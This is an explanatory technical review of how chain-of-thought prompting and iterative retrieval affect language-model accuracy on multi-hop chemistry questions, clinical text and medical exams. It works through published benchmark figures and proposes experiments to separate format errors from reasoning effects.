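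The natural reply is that a valid chain is useful wherever it came from. Readers can check each line of a mathematical proof without knowing how its author found it. Similarly, someone given the sentence about rapamycin and the fact that *Drosophila* is a fruit fly can judge the verdict without knowing anything about the model.

This reply is convincing when the reader can check every step and has all the relevant evidence. It is less convincing for a claim on which studies conflict. A model could build its argument from the one abstract that links alcohol to a lower risk of thyroid cancer and leave out the studies that found higher risks of other cancers. Each step would be valid, but the reader would still be misled. The reply also doesn't help anyone predict how the model will behave on the next claim, since that depends on the process that produces its answers. An evaluator can test whether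 the written steps are part of that process by changing one, such as replacing "lived longer" with "died sooner", and having the model continue from there. If the verdict stays the same, the model probably wasn't relying on that step.

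## Retrieving once or step by step in multi-hop science questions

When a system has to find its own evidence, each intermediate conclusion in a chain of reasoning can also supply the words for the next search. Iterative retrieval searches several times this way, basing each query on what it has already found.

### Why one search misses later hops

*Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a question about the country where the roller coaster Lost Gravity was manufactured. Searching Wikipedia with the question returns a page that doesn't give the country. A reader has to learn that Mack Rides built the ride, then look up that company. The question doesn't mention Mack Rides, so a search based on it is unlikely to find the company's page.

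The losses grow with the number of hops. Suppose a search finds a document 90% of the time when the query names its subject and 40% of the time when it doesn't. If a chain has three documents and a single query names only the subject of the first, the search finds all three about 14% of the time (0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4). Three searches that each name the right subject find all three about 73% of the time (0.9³).

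A document like the Lost Gravity page is also easy to undervalue because it doesn't contain the answer. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) reports that how useful a document is on its own doesn't predict how useful it is in a multi-step search.

### IRCoT

Trivedi and colleagues' method, IRCoT, turns the model's chain of thought into a series of queries:

1. Search with the question and keep the top few paragraphs.
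2. Give the model the question, the paragraphs and its reasoning so far. Keep only the next sentence it writes.
3. Search with that sentence and add the results to the collection, up to 15 paragraphs.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a sentence contains "answer is" or the model has taken eight steps.
5. Give the model all the collected paragraphs and have it answer from scratch.

Unlike in ReAct, the model doesn't decide when to search, and it doesn't write separate queries. It has already reached an answer before the last step, but using the answer from the reasoning in step 2 gave worse results.

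The original tests used GPT-3 and 500 questions from each of four general-knowledge datasets. The table shows the gains over a single search, which could also return up to 15 paragraphs.

| Dataset | Gain in recall of gold paragraphs | Gain in answer F1 |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 11.3 | 7.1 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 22.6 | 13.2 |
| MuSiQue | 12.5 | 7.1 |
| IIRC | 21.2 | None |

On IIRC, much better retrieval did not improve GPT-3's answers, probably because the model had already learned many of them in training. It scored about as well there with no documents. On the other datasets, a 3-billion-parameter model with IRCoT outperformed GPT-3 with a single search, even though GPT-3 is 58 times larger. The comparison limits both methods to the same number of paragraphs but not the same number of model calls, and IRCoT needs one call for every sentence of reasoning.

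### A chemistry benchmark with known chains

Testing iterative retrieval on science requires questions with known chains of evidence, which ChemKGMultiHopQA provides for chemistry. Khodadad, Shiraee Kasmaee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multi-Hop Reasoning in Large Language Models*, built it from the introductions of papers on ChemRxiv, a chemistry preprint server. They used language models to extract chemical entities and the relations between them, then linked these into a network. From this network they sampled paths of one to four links, each link from a different text, and had a model turn each path into one question with a short answer.

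One question asks which process uses a substance made from carbon dioxide as a safer substitute for a gas. The answer is carbonylation, and finding it requires combining two passages. One states that carbon dioxide can be turned into formic acid, and the other that formic acid can replace toxic carbon monoxide in carbonylation.

The models Khodadad and colleagues tested answered 34% of the questions correctly on average without documents and 66% with the gold passages. They conclude that reasoning errors persist even with perfect retrieval. In a sample of 50 questions that many models missed, 61% of the wrong answers came from the supplied text and the other 39% didn't appear in it.

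Chaining facts together can't be the main difficulty, though, because the models got only 61% to 81% of the one-hop questions right, which require no chaining, even when given the gold passage. GPT-5 missed 25% of the one-hop questions and 32% of the four-hop ones, so most of its errors on long chains may have little to do with length.

Some of the errors probably come from the questions themselves. Chemists rated 12 of 120 sampled questions as poor, mostly because those questions had more than one valid answer. The gold passages can also be incomplete. The formic acid question mentions the acid's antibacterial and preservative properties, which neither printed passage mentions. A reader can still answer that question, but a similar gap could make another question impossible to answer from the gold evidence alone.

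### Eleven models and up to five searches

In *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence*, Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on 1,186 of these questions. Several of the researchers had also worked on the benchmark. Each model answered every question with no documents, with the gold passages, and with iterative retrieval.

In the iterative condition, a controller program first searched using the question and gave the model the top ten passages, each about 220 words long. The model then wrote a partial answer and either stopped or wrote a new query. After each further search, the controller gave it the ten new passages, up to two of the best passages from each earlier search, and its previous queries and partial answers. The model could make at most five searches and had to base its final answer on the passages.

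| Model | No documents | Gold evidence | Iterative retrieval | Output tokens, gold | Output tokens, iterative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.0% | 73.9% | 87.7% | 552 | 3,525 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 39.8% | 73.3% | 86.1% | 715 | 4,309 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, standard | 37.5% | 68.1% | 84.5% | 30 | 715 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.3% | 73.9% | 84.4% | 1,184 | 7,215 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 39.0% | 72.5% | 82.3% | 573 | 3,671 |
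| GPT-4o | 32.3% | 56.3% | 82.0% | 10 | 449 |
| GPT-5 | 45.1% | 71.7% | 80.9% | 713 | 5,593 |
| GLM 4.6 | 35.5% | 72.5% | 78.7% | 752 | 4,304 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 40.9% | 72.3% | 77.7% | 780 | 5,293 |
| Mistral Large | 32.3% | 72.6% | 75.3% | 14 | 513 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25.1% | 53.5% | 70.4% | 11 | 429 |
| **Average** | **37.2%** | **69.1%** | **80.9%** | | |

All eleven models did better when they searched than when they received the gold passages, which is surprising because the questions were written from those passages. Astaraki and colleagues conclude that searching and reasoning in stages often matters more than having ideal evidence. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest.

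### How much of the gain is written reasoning

A simpler explanation may be the difference in written reasoning. GPT-4o answered in about 10 tokens with gold evidence, which left no room to reason in writing, but wrote 449 tokens with iterative retrieval. The main comparison therefore changes both the evidence and the amount of written reasoning.

Astaraki and colleagues tested this with an ablation, an experiment that changes one factor at a time. They gave three of the models the gold passages again, but told them to split the question into parts, find evidence for each part and check that evidence before answering.

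| Model | Gold evidence | Gold evidence with chain-of-thought | Iterative retrieval | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 78.1% | 82.0% | 85% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, standard | 68.1% | 81.5% | 84.5% | 81% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 73.3% | 83.2% | 86.1% | 78% |

The last column is the gain from chain-of-thought divided by the gain from iterative retrieval. For GPT-4o it is

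(78.08 − 56.32) / (81.96 − 56.32) = 21.76 / 25.64 ≈ 0.85

Most of the advantage over "ideal evidence" therefore disappears when the model is allowed to reason about that evidence in writing. Even the thinking version of Claude, which already reasons before answering, gained 10 points from the more detailed instructions.

Iterative retrieval keeps a lead of 2.9 to 3.9 points. If the runs are treated as independent samples, the lead is about two standard errors for each model, so it may well be real but is not firmly established. Astaraki and colleagues attribute it to the staging of search and reasoning. They point out that the standard version of Claude scored lower with gold evidence than with iterative retrieval, even though it wrote more (910 tokens against 715). Output length is therefore unlikely to explain the lead, but the conditions differ in other ways too.

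The largest difference is the amount of text. The first search alone returns about 2,200 words, while the gold passages for a four-hop question total only about 750 tokens. A model that searches may therefore find facts that the gold passages lack. The difference also counts against Astaraki and colleagues' suggestion that iterative retrieval helps by keeping the model focused on a small amount of text, since iterative retrieval gives the model more to read.

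The results on one-hop questions support the same conclusion. All eleven models missed eight of these questions when given the gold evidence, but at least one model solved each of the eight with iterative retrieval. One-hop questions have no chain to work through in stages, so the extra passages or the written reasoning more likely explain the improvement.

The gold evidence may also have varied between models. For seven of the eleven models, the scores without documents and with gold evidence are identical to those that Khodadad and colleagues published, so Astaraki and colleagues probably reused the earlier runs. In those runs, the gold evidence added about 1,400 tokens to GPT-4o's prompt but fewer than 500 to GPT-5's, although the two prompts were the same length without it. If the ablation used the shorter version of the evidence, part of GPT-4o's 22-point gain could come from a cleaner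 prompt rather than from reasoning.

Grading is another possible cause. The judge model accepts a long reply if it names the right entity, so an explanation has more chances to pass than a bare answer.

To help separate these causes, an evaluator could also put all the passages that a model collected over its searches into one prompt and have the model reason about them in writing. If it did as well as before, the lead would come from the extra text, while a worse result would mean that retrieving it in stages matters.

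The study also doesn't test an ordinary single search. Nobody using a real system has the gold passages, so the practical choice is between one search with written reasoning and several searches. These results don't show how large the difference between those two options is.

### Where iterative retrieval failed

Astaraki and colleagues used a language model to compare each run with the known chain and label what went wrong. A run can have several labels. The accuracies cover only questions that the tested model couldn't answer without documents.

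| Failure | How often | Accuracy with the failure | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed hop: no passage covers one of the links | 16% of runs on average | 49.2% | 77.9% |
| Distractor: the search settles on a similar but wrong group of compounds | 11% to 24% of questions, depending on the model | 30.9% | 84.8% |
| Stopping too early | 3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (standard), 23% for GPT-5 | 61.5% | 74.2% |
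| Stopping too late | Common in older models | 73.2% | 74.2% |
| Composition error: the right entity is in the passages, but the answer doesn't clearly name it | 87.3% of wrong answers | Not applicable | Not applicable |

(For the two stopping errors, the last column gives the accuracy of runs that stopped at a suitable time. An appendix table puts the distractor rates slightly higher, at 15% to 26%.)

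In one distractor error, the question was which class of ligands chemists use alongside a group of phosphorus compounds. The first search found a sentence naming the answer, N-heterocyclic carbenes. Later searches made the right answer harder to pick out by returning more and more text about phosphines, which belong to that group, and the model answered "phosphine ligands".

Composition errors made up 58.6% of the wrong answers even when every hop was covered, but this may not mean that finding evidence is rarely the problem. The label requires only that the right entity appear somewhere in the retrieved text, and after several searches there may be dozens of passages. Some of the errors are also debatable. In one, the model answered "actinide chemistry" when the expected answer was "uranium chemistry". Uranium is an actinide, so the answer is too general but hardly shows a breakdown in reasoning.

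Ambiguous questions could also explain some of these errors. The chemists' ratings suggest that about 10% of the questions are poor, and these could account for much of the 12.3% of questions that Claude Sonnet 4.5 still got wrong.

The stopping errors are easier to act on. Stopping too early lowered scores by about 13 points, while stopping too late lowered them by one point and cost some money. GPT-5 was especially quick to stop. On multi-hop questions it could answer from memory, it stopped searching after one step with evidence still missing 32% of the time, despite instructions to verify its answers. The standard version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet never did this.

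Averages can also hide large changes in individual answers. Mistral Large scored only 2.7 points higher with iterative retrieval than with gold evidence, a net gain of about 32 questions. Yet it solved 13.8% of the questions, about 164, only with iterative retrieval, so it must have missed at least 130 that it had answered correctly with gold evidence.

On average, models gave wrong answers after searching to 6.7% of the questions they had answered correctly without documents. The rate was 2.7% for the standard version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 14.1% for Mistral Large. Random variation between runs would cause some of these changes, but it is unlikely to explain the fivefold difference between the two models.

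### Searching for principles

Many hard science problems require a principle that the problem doesn't mention, such as a formula or a reaction mechanism, rather than facts about an unknown entity. *RAISE* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for these problems. The model first splits the problem into subquestions and writes a query for each. It then rewrites each query to include the reasoning that the subquestion calls for, searches Wikipedia, and answers the subquestions in order.

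For example, to answer a subquestion about the reduced mass of a molecule made of atoms X and Y, RAISE searches with the formula for reduced mass. HyDE, an earlier method that searches with a made-up answer, uses invented atomic masses for X and Y, which are unlikely to lead to a useful page.

These are the results for Mistral Small 3.1 on 198 graduate-level questions from GPQA:

| Method | Accuracy |
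|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 42.4% |
| Chain-of-thought with one search | 46.0% |
| Subquestions, no search | 44.9% |
| Subquestions, each used as a query | 46.0% |
| Subquestions with HyDE queries | 46.5% |
| RAISE | 51.0% |

Oh and colleagues report a relative gain of 9.8% over the best baseline, which amounts to 4.5 percentage points, or nine questions. Each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points. On the hard science questions of another benchmark, SuperGPQA, a smaller model's score rose from 15 to 20 correct answers out of 199, a relative gain of 33.3%. Most of those questions have ten options, so guessing would do about as well.

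RAISE came first on all seven test sets and with all three models tried on GPQA, which is better evidence than any single result. But the better queries may not be the only reason, because RAISE also discards passages that match the query poorly, and the baselines don't seem to have had this filter.

RAISE works step by step but isn't fully iterative, because it writes its queries before it has answered any subquestion. It couldn't, for example, learn that Mack Rides built Lost Gravity and then search for Mack Rides. It suits problems where the kind of knowledge missing is clear from the start.

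### Training a model to search

All the methods so far rely on prompts. Developers can also use reinforcement learning to train a model to search. The model attempts many questions, and training reinforces the attempts that earn a reward. *PaperSearchQA* (2026) applies this to biomedical research, using about 60,000 questions generated from PubMed abstracts and letting the model search 16 million abstracts. An answer earned a reward of 1 if it exactly matched an accepted answer and 0 otherwise. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on the new test set and on questions written by people for BioASQ.

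| Method | PaperSearchQA | BioASQ |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 27.5% | 24.9% |
| Chain-of-thought | 29.7% | 23.4% |
| One search | 36.5% | 29.7% |
| Search-o1, a prompted search loop | 36.5% | 31.5% |
| PaperQA2, a system for questions about papers | 37.1% | 32.8% |
| Trained search agent | 51.0% | 44.8% |

The prompted loop did little or no better than a single search, which makes sense because every question in the new dataset can be answered from one abstract. In the paper's table, the trained agent scored about 15 points higher than a single search on both tests, though the text gives 9.3 for BioASQ.

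Better searching may explain only part of the improvement. Scoring by exact match also rewards a model for learning how answers are usually worded, and none of the baselines had this training. Training the same model without a search tool would show how much that contributes. The agent's behavior after training doesn't suggest elaborate reasoning either, since it mostly extracted keywords, searched, and answered right after reading the results.

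Other work comes closer to multi-hop science but doesn't settle whether training helps there. *DeepStress* (2026) describes SpiqaDR, a 3-billion-parameter agent trained on questions that draw on small groups of machine-learning papers linked by citations. Training rewarded the agent for finding the right papers as well as for its answers. *Agentic-R* (2026) trains a retriever and a search agent together over several rounds, so that the retriever learns from the agent's improving queries. This retriever improved answers and reduced the number of searches. The tests cover general questions, and the paper names GPQA as an example of the harder scientific reasoning still to be tried.

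### When more searches are worth the cost

Output token counts don't include the text the model reads. In Astaraki and colleagues' setup, a model that uses all five searches reads 10, 12, 14, 16 and then 18 passages, for a total of 70. That is about 15,000 words, seven times as much as with a single search. Running the whole test cost about $110 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, or 9 cents per question. DeepSeek R1 cost about $40 and scored 5 points lower. Mistral Large cost over $100 and had the second-lowest accuracy.

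Searches of the research literature can cost far more. In *ScholarCatalyst* (2026), which tests how well agents find papers that could inspire new research, every agent that used the recent model Claude Fable 5.1 cost more than a dollar per query. Searching repeatedly can also bring only a modest benefit. In *ScholarQuest* (2026), agents that did so found 27% to 31% of the relevant papers in their top 100 results, compared with about 21% for the best single searches.

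Written reasoning is usually the better improvement to try first because it uses fewer tokens than iterative retrieval. With gold evidence, written reasoning raised GPT-4o's score by 22 points and added 252 output tokens. Iterative retrieval raised it by 4 more points but added another 187 output tokens and many more input tokens. The comparison is biased toward reasoning, because a single real search would miss some of the gold passages and leave more for later searches to find.

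Additional searches are most useful when a later query depends on an earlier answer, or when a document is too long for one search to find the right part. *AgenticRAG* reports such a case with long financial filings. Its agent used about 115,000 tokens per question, 7.8 times as many as a single search, and answered 92% correctly, close to the 94% it reached with gold evidence. For most SciFact claims, where the evidence is in one abstract, a second search helps mainly when the first fails.

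## Testing chain-of-thought on medical text and questions

SciFact is already mostly biomedical, so moving from it to medicine changes the text and the task more than the subject. Its abstracts are edited prose that states findings, while a patient record is a series of notes, often hurried and full of abbreviations, lab values and conditions that may be current or long past. The task might be to list the symptoms in a note, assign a billing code, predict a diagnosis or answer an exam question. If chain-of-thought (CoT) does worse on medical tasks than on scientific claims, where its results were already mixed, any of these changes could be the reason.

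### Ninety-five models on clinical text

In *BRIDGE*, Wu, Gu and colleagues (2025) assembled 87 tasks in nine languages from 59 collections of clinical text. Of these tasks, 68 come from health records and case reports, and 19 come from online consultations. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025), which shares many authors with *BRIDGE*, compared direct answering with CoT on these tasks for 95 models. The direct prompt required an answer in a set format with no explanation. The CoT prompt asked for a step-by-step solution and a detailed analysis before the answer. A model's overall score is its average over the 87 tasks, out of 100.

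Scores fell for 82 of the 95 models. These are some of the results:

| Model | Direct answer | Chain-of-thought | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.8 | 43.3 | −1.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.2 | 42.1 | −2.1 |
| GPT-4o | 44.2 | 40.7 | −3.5 |
| MedGemma 27B (medical) | 40.8 | 38.2 | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 34.1 | 36.2 | +2.2 |
| BioMistral 7B (medical) | 20.4 | 10.8 | −9.6 |

(The changes were calculated from unrounded scores.) The other 13 models gained at most 2.2 points, and ten of them gained less than one point. Each score has a 95% interval of about 0.8 points either way, so GPT-4o's loss is clearly real, while most of the gains could be chance. All the models are now more than a year old.

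### Which models and answers lost most

Wu and colleagues conclude that weaker models' scores fall more, but their results show this only in relative terms. They divided the models into five groups by direct-answer score, and the average relative loss rose from 5.8% in the strongest group to 9.9% in the weakest. In points, the strongest group lost more, about 2.4 compared with about 1.7 for the weakest. A drop of 2 points is 10% of a score of 20 but only 5% of a score of 40, so low starting scores make the weaker models' losses look larger.

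For four models, Wu and colleagues also sorted each task's items by the length of the model's chain. GPT-4o's relative loss grew from roughly 5% on the items with the shortest chains to 15% on those with the longest. Performance with direct answers to the same items declined much less, so item difficulty can't fully explain the trend. But a model may write a longer chain because it has already made an error, so the length may not be what causes the loss.

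Scores were higher and losses smaller when the chain's medical concepts matched the record's more closely, on both of two measures. A program extracted the concepts from each record and chain and calculated their overlap and coverage. Overlap is the number of shared concepts divided by the number of different concepts across both texts, and coverage is the share of the record's concepts that appear in the chain. If a record has 10 concepts and a chain has 8, with 6 in common, overlap is 6/12 = 0.50 and coverage is 6/10 = 0.60. Wrong answers tended to have chains with more numbers, units and abbreviations, such as "plt" for platelet count.

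The researchers used OpenAI's o3 to classify the errors in chains from three difficult tasks that involved predicting death or making a diagnosis from hospital records. The table gives the share of chains with each type of error.

| Type of error | Me-LLaMA 70B (medical) | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5-72B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented or false content | 27.5% | 25.4% | 23.1% | 7.7% |
| Important facts left out | 87.8% | 3.0% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
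| Incomplete reasoning | 96.8% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.2% |

Almost all the omissions come from Me-LLaMA, so they reflect that model more than CoT. A clinical expert reviewed 200 cases and, for each error type, confirmed at least 97% of the errors o3 had flagged, but this doesn't measure how many errors o3 missed. The expert also noticed chains that treated a condition from the patient's history as current.

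GPT-4o's chains contained few errors, yet its overall score fell by 8%. This is a reason to look for causes besides bad reasoning, although the three tasks may not be typical of the other 84.

### How much the scoring could explain

Many BRIDGE tasks don't look like reasoning tests. In event extraction, for example, an answer counts only if the model finds the right item and all its attributes, such as a symptom and its severity. Open questions and summaries are scored with ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference text. CoT could lower that score by changing the wording of a correct answer.

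A long reply also has more chances to break the required format. When the scoring program couldn't read a classification answer, it substituted a random label, and it treated an unreadable extraction answer as empty. Suppose a model is 80% accurate on a task with two equally common labels, and CoT makes another 5% of its answers unreadable. Random labels are right half the time, so the score falls by

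0.05 × (80 − 50) = 1.5 points

even if the reasoning is perfect. That is close to the loss of many models in the study. Wu and colleagues restricted their analysis of concepts to models with more than 90% readable answers under CoT, which suggests that format was a real problem for some of the others.

The exact wording of the prompt matters less. The researchers tried five pairs of prompts on four large models, and CoT lowered the score by 1.2 to 3.4 points in all 20 comparisons. They didn't optimize the prompts or include worked examples in them.

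Examples had a much larger effect than CoT. Adding five solved examples to the direct prompt raised GPT-4o's score by 8.4 points and helped 91 of the 95 models. The researchers picked the examples at random, so they probably helped mainly by showing the models what an answer to each task should look like. These prompts may also have led the models to write very little reasoning. In Ariel and colleagues' experiments on grade-school math, five examples with answers alone cut the share of long replies from 43.7% to 4.0%.

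Reasoning in the supposedly direct answers is unlikely to have caused the losses. It makes the two conditions more alike, which should shrink a gain or loss but not reverse it. DeepSeek-R1 reasons in both conditions, so its 2.1-point loss measures the effect of asking it to reason again in its reply.

### Built-in reasoning helped on the same tasks

BRIDGE also includes a more direct test of reasoning, because its creators ran eight Qwen3 models with their built-in reasoning mode both on and off. The averages of the eight models' published scores are:

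| | Direct prompt | CoT prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **Built-in reasoning off** | 32.0 | 31.0 |
| **Built-in reasoning on** | 36.1 | 34.0 |

Built-in reasoning raised the scores of all eight models by 1.7 to 6.1 points with the direct prompt. Asking for a chain of thought lowered the average score whether built-in reasoning was on or off. So reasoning before answering can improve performance on clinical text, even when asking a model to write out its reasoning in the reply does not.

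The CoT prompt lowered Qwen3-32B's score by about 6.5 points in both modes. Excluding this model reduces the average loss with built-in reasoning off from 1.0 to 0.2 points. The steep drop could well be a format problem, since it appears in both modes but in only one model of the family.

The effect of built-in reasoning depends on the task. These are the scores of two of the models with the direct prompt:

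| Task | Qwen3-8B, off | Qwen3-8B, on | Qwen3-235B, off | Qwen3-235B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, including diagnosis | 61.7 | 67.4 | 66.8 | 68.4 |
| Finding medical terms | 26.1 | 38.6 | 36.6 | 42.5 |
| Extracting events and their attributes | 15.5 | 23.9 | 21.3 | 24.9 |
| Judging entailment | 81.1 | 81.3 | 83.8 | 85.3 |
| Assigning medical codes | 1.8 | 4.9 | 4.2 | 7.1 |
| Rating the similarity of two texts | 46.0 | 39.9 | 46.9 | 37.9 |
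| Answering open questions | 17.9 | 15.8 | 16.5 | 15.1 |
| Summarizing | 31.2 | 30.6 | 31.9 | 31.4 |

The gains in extraction may be large because the task takes more than copying from the text. A model may need to work out what an abbreviation refers to, or whether a symptom is current, before it can list the item correctly. The gains are small on entailment, the closest of these tasks to SciFact. Word-overlap scoring may explain part of the losses on open questions and summaries, but it can't explain the drop in similarity rating, which is scored by accuracy.

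### An exam study and its missing endings

Models do far better on medical exam questions than on patient records, which are less tidy. Wu and colleagues point out that DeepSeek-R1 scored 92 on questions from the US medical licensing exam but 44.2 on BRIDGE. The two scales aren't equivalent, since a good summary rarely scores near 100 on ROUGE, but the gap is large.

CoT can lower scores on exams too. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, gave the 4-billion-parameter version of MedGemma, Google's open medical model, 4,183 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. It got 47.6% right with direct answers and 41.9% with CoT. CoT corrected 512 answers and spoiled 750, a net loss of 238 questions, or 5.7 points. The McNemar test gives

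z = (750 − 512)/√(750 + 512) ≈ 6.7

which is far beyond the threshold of 1.96. (The paper also reports that both methods got 1,511 questions right. That is about 270 too many to fit the two accuracies, but the test doesn't use this number.)

One of the spoiled answers was to a question about organophosphate poisoning. Organophosphates, found in some pesticides, block the enzyme that breaks down the signaling chemical acetylcholine, so acetylcholine builds up. Atropine counters this by blocking many of acetylcholine's effects. MedGemma's chain correctly identified the poisoning and named atropine as the antidote, but it continued past that point, and the recorded answer was neostigmine. Neostigmine blocks the same enzyme as the poison, so it would make the patient worse.

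Sadanandan and Behzadan attribute such cases to long deliberation, in which a model moves from the right answer to a wrong one. But their scoring could produce the same pattern. They cut off each reply after 256 tokens, and a program took the first valid letter as the answer. A chain that discusses the options in order starts with A, so the program may record A before the model has chosen an answer.

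This seems to have happened in an example about a baby with a white patch in the mouth. The chain starts with reasons why option A, tuberculosis, is unlikely and breaks off during option B, but the recorded answer is A. The recorded answer is also A in the two other CoT failures with lettered options printed in the paper. Over the whole test, A's share of the answers rose from 45.9% with direct answering to 52.3% with CoT, although A was correct only 32.2% of the time.

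Sadanandan and Behzadan reject parsing errors as an explanation for the 5.7-point loss because the program failed to find an answer in only 2.1% of the CoT replies. That figure doesn't include replies the program misread, so parsing errors may still account for some of the loss. The published figures aren't enough to determine how much.

Another of the study's results also suggests that CoT does not generally reduce accuracy. With three worked examples in the prompt, MedGemma scored 40.8% with CoT and 35.7% with direct answers. The study's claim that reordering the options usually changes the model's answer also needs checking. Accuracy fell to 20.2% after one reordering, below the 25% expected from guessing, but averaged 45.1% over four orderings in a separate experiment. An error in matching the reordered options to the answer key could explain the difference.

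### Where chain-of-thought helped

For *PersianMedQA*, Ranjbar Kalahroodi, Karimi and colleagues (2025) collected 20,785 questions from Iranian medical exams and tested CoT on four models. The two large models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, gained about 2%, with the largest gains on questions about patients. The two small models, one medical and one Persian, hardly changed. GPT-4.1 already scored 83.1% with direct answers, so CoT had limited room to help. On the 5,236 test questions, a gain of 2 percentage points would be about 105 more correct answers, which is probably too many to be chance.

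Besides asking for reasoning, the CoT prompt named the question's medical specialty and told the model to explain why each of the other options was wrong. Naming the specialty made little difference when the researchers tested it separately, but going through every option may have helped.

A medical specialist reviewed GPT-4.1's reasoning chains and found errors that more reasoning would not necessarily fix. One question was about the next step for a patient with a weakened immune system and a suspected fungal infection of the sinuses. The answer key listed endoscopy and biopsy, but the model chose an MRI first, which the specialist described as the Western protocol. In another case, the model failed to identify which stomach drug acts on a particular receptor and chose a common treatment instead.

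CoT can help much more when the task involves measurements. *WearableQA* (2026) tests models on questions about data from wearable health devices, and most did better with CoT. Claude Opus 4.6 gained up to 27 points on questions about a single signal and up to 14 on questions that combine several. Open models gained only 2 to 3 points on average. CoT also made models choose answer letters more evenly. One small Llama model gave the same letter 51% of the time when it answered directly, but spread its answers almost evenly with CoT. The MedGemma result was the opposite, which adds to the suspicion about how that study read the model's answers.

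A separate team, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), also found losses on medical images in *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts*. Average accuracy across five sets of questions was lower with CoT for all seven models tested, by 1.4 to 14.3 points. The researchers suspected that the models misread the image and then reasoned from the mistake. On one dataset, they gave four models the location of the relevant region and an expert-level description of the image. For three of them, CoT then scored 0.1 to 0.2 points above direct answering, so the help removed the loss but did not give CoT a clear advantage.

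### Competing explanations and a test to separate them

In the Qwen3 results, built-in reasoning helped extraction more than most other tasks. This fits poorly with the idea that extraction needs no chain-of-thought, though the idea could still be true of simple extraction, such as copying a date.

Drift in long chains fits both the organophosphate case and the trend with length in GPT-4o's answers. But length alone can't be the problem, because Wu and colleagues found that, among recent large models, those with longer outputs did better at classifying English clinical text. These were mostly models trained to reason, which may be better at noticing and correcting a mistake in a long chain.

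Weak reasoning could explain why small models gained nothing on PersianMedQA, and why CoT helped Claude Opus 4.6 much more than the open models on WearableQA. It doesn't explain why GPT-4o lost more points on BRIDGE than many weaker models.

Format errors are the most likely explanation for part of the loss on BRIDGE and in the MedGemma study. They could also explain why built-in reasoning helped where CoT prompts did not, since models usually keep built-in reasoning separate from the reply that the program scores. But these models were also trained to reason, so the separation may not be the main reason for their advantage.

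An experiment could compare the explanations on the same items. The model would first write a chain of thought. A second call would then give it the record and some or all of that chain and ask only for the answer in the required format, much like the two-call method of Kojima and colleagues.

| Explanation | What to compare | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Format errors | An answer in the same reply as the chain, and an answer from a second call | The second call removes most of the loss |
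| Drift | Second calls that supply the first quarter, half or all of the same chain | Accuracy peaks before the end of the chain |
| Weak reasoning | Second calls with the model's own chain and with a stronger model's chain | Only the stronger model's chain beats direct answering |
| Extraction needs no chain | All of these conditions, separately for extraction and diagnosis | Chains help with diagnosis but not extraction |

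Cutting the chain at set points would solve the problem with the existing evidence on length, because the item and the reasoning before the cut would stay the same. When giving a stronger model's chain to a weaker model, the evaluator would have to remove any statement of the answer, or the weaker model could copy it. Even then, the chain might supply medical facts that the weaker model lacks, so a gain would show that better content helps but not whether the facts or the inferences caused it.

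An open model such as Qwen3-8B would suit this test because its built-in reasoning can be turned off for the main comparison and on for an additional one. Forced answers would work as a baseline for diagnosis, where the answer is a short label, but a 16-token limit would cut off most extraction lists. If chains change whether an answer is correct on 16% of items, as in the earlier SciFact example, detecting a 2-point effect takes about 3,100 items. BRIDGE has 138,472 test items, enough to test extraction and diagnosis separately.

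## Testing retrieval on medical questions

Retrieval seems well suited to medicine, where guidelines change and doctors need sources they can check. *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Xiong, Jin and colleagues, 2024) reports a gain of up to 18%, which later studies often cite. The figure is correct, but most of the gain comes from questions whose answers are in the documents being searched.

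### Where the 18% comes from

Xiong and colleagues combined five sets of multiple-choice questions into a benchmark called MIRAGE and built a retrieval system, MedRAG, to test on it. Three of the sets contain exam questions. MedQA draws on the US medical licensing exam, MedMCQA on Indian entrance exams, and MMLU-Med is the medical part of MMLU. The other two, PubMedQA and BioASQ, contain yes-or-no questions about research findings, and PubMedQA also allows "maybe".

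Six models answered every question with chain-of-thought, once without documents and once with 32 retrieved passages. The passages came from PubMed abstracts, textbooks, Wikipedia and StatPearls, a clinical reference work. The retrievers were given only the question, without the answer options, because a real user would not have any.

All six models gained on average, from 0.5 points for PMC-LLaMA, a small medical model, to 10.9 for GPT-3.5. The 18% is GPT-3.5's relative gain (10.9/60.7). These are its scores and those of GPT-4, with the last row calculated from the others:

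| Dataset | Questions | GPT-3.5, no documents | GPT-3.5, retrieval | GPT-4, no documents | GPT-4, retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Med | 1,089 | 72.9 | 75.5 | 89.4 | 87.2 |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 65.0 | 66.6 | 84.0 | 82.8 |
| MedMCQA | 4,183 | 55.3 | 58.0 | 69.9 | 66.7 |
| PubMedQA | 500 | 36.0 | 67.4 | 39.6 | 70.6 |
| BioASQ | 618 | 74.3 | 90.3 | 84.3 | 92.6 |
| **Average of the five sets** | | **60.7** | **71.6** | **73.4** | **80.0** |
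| **All questions together** | 7,663 | **59.7** | **65.2** | **74.2** | **74.6** |

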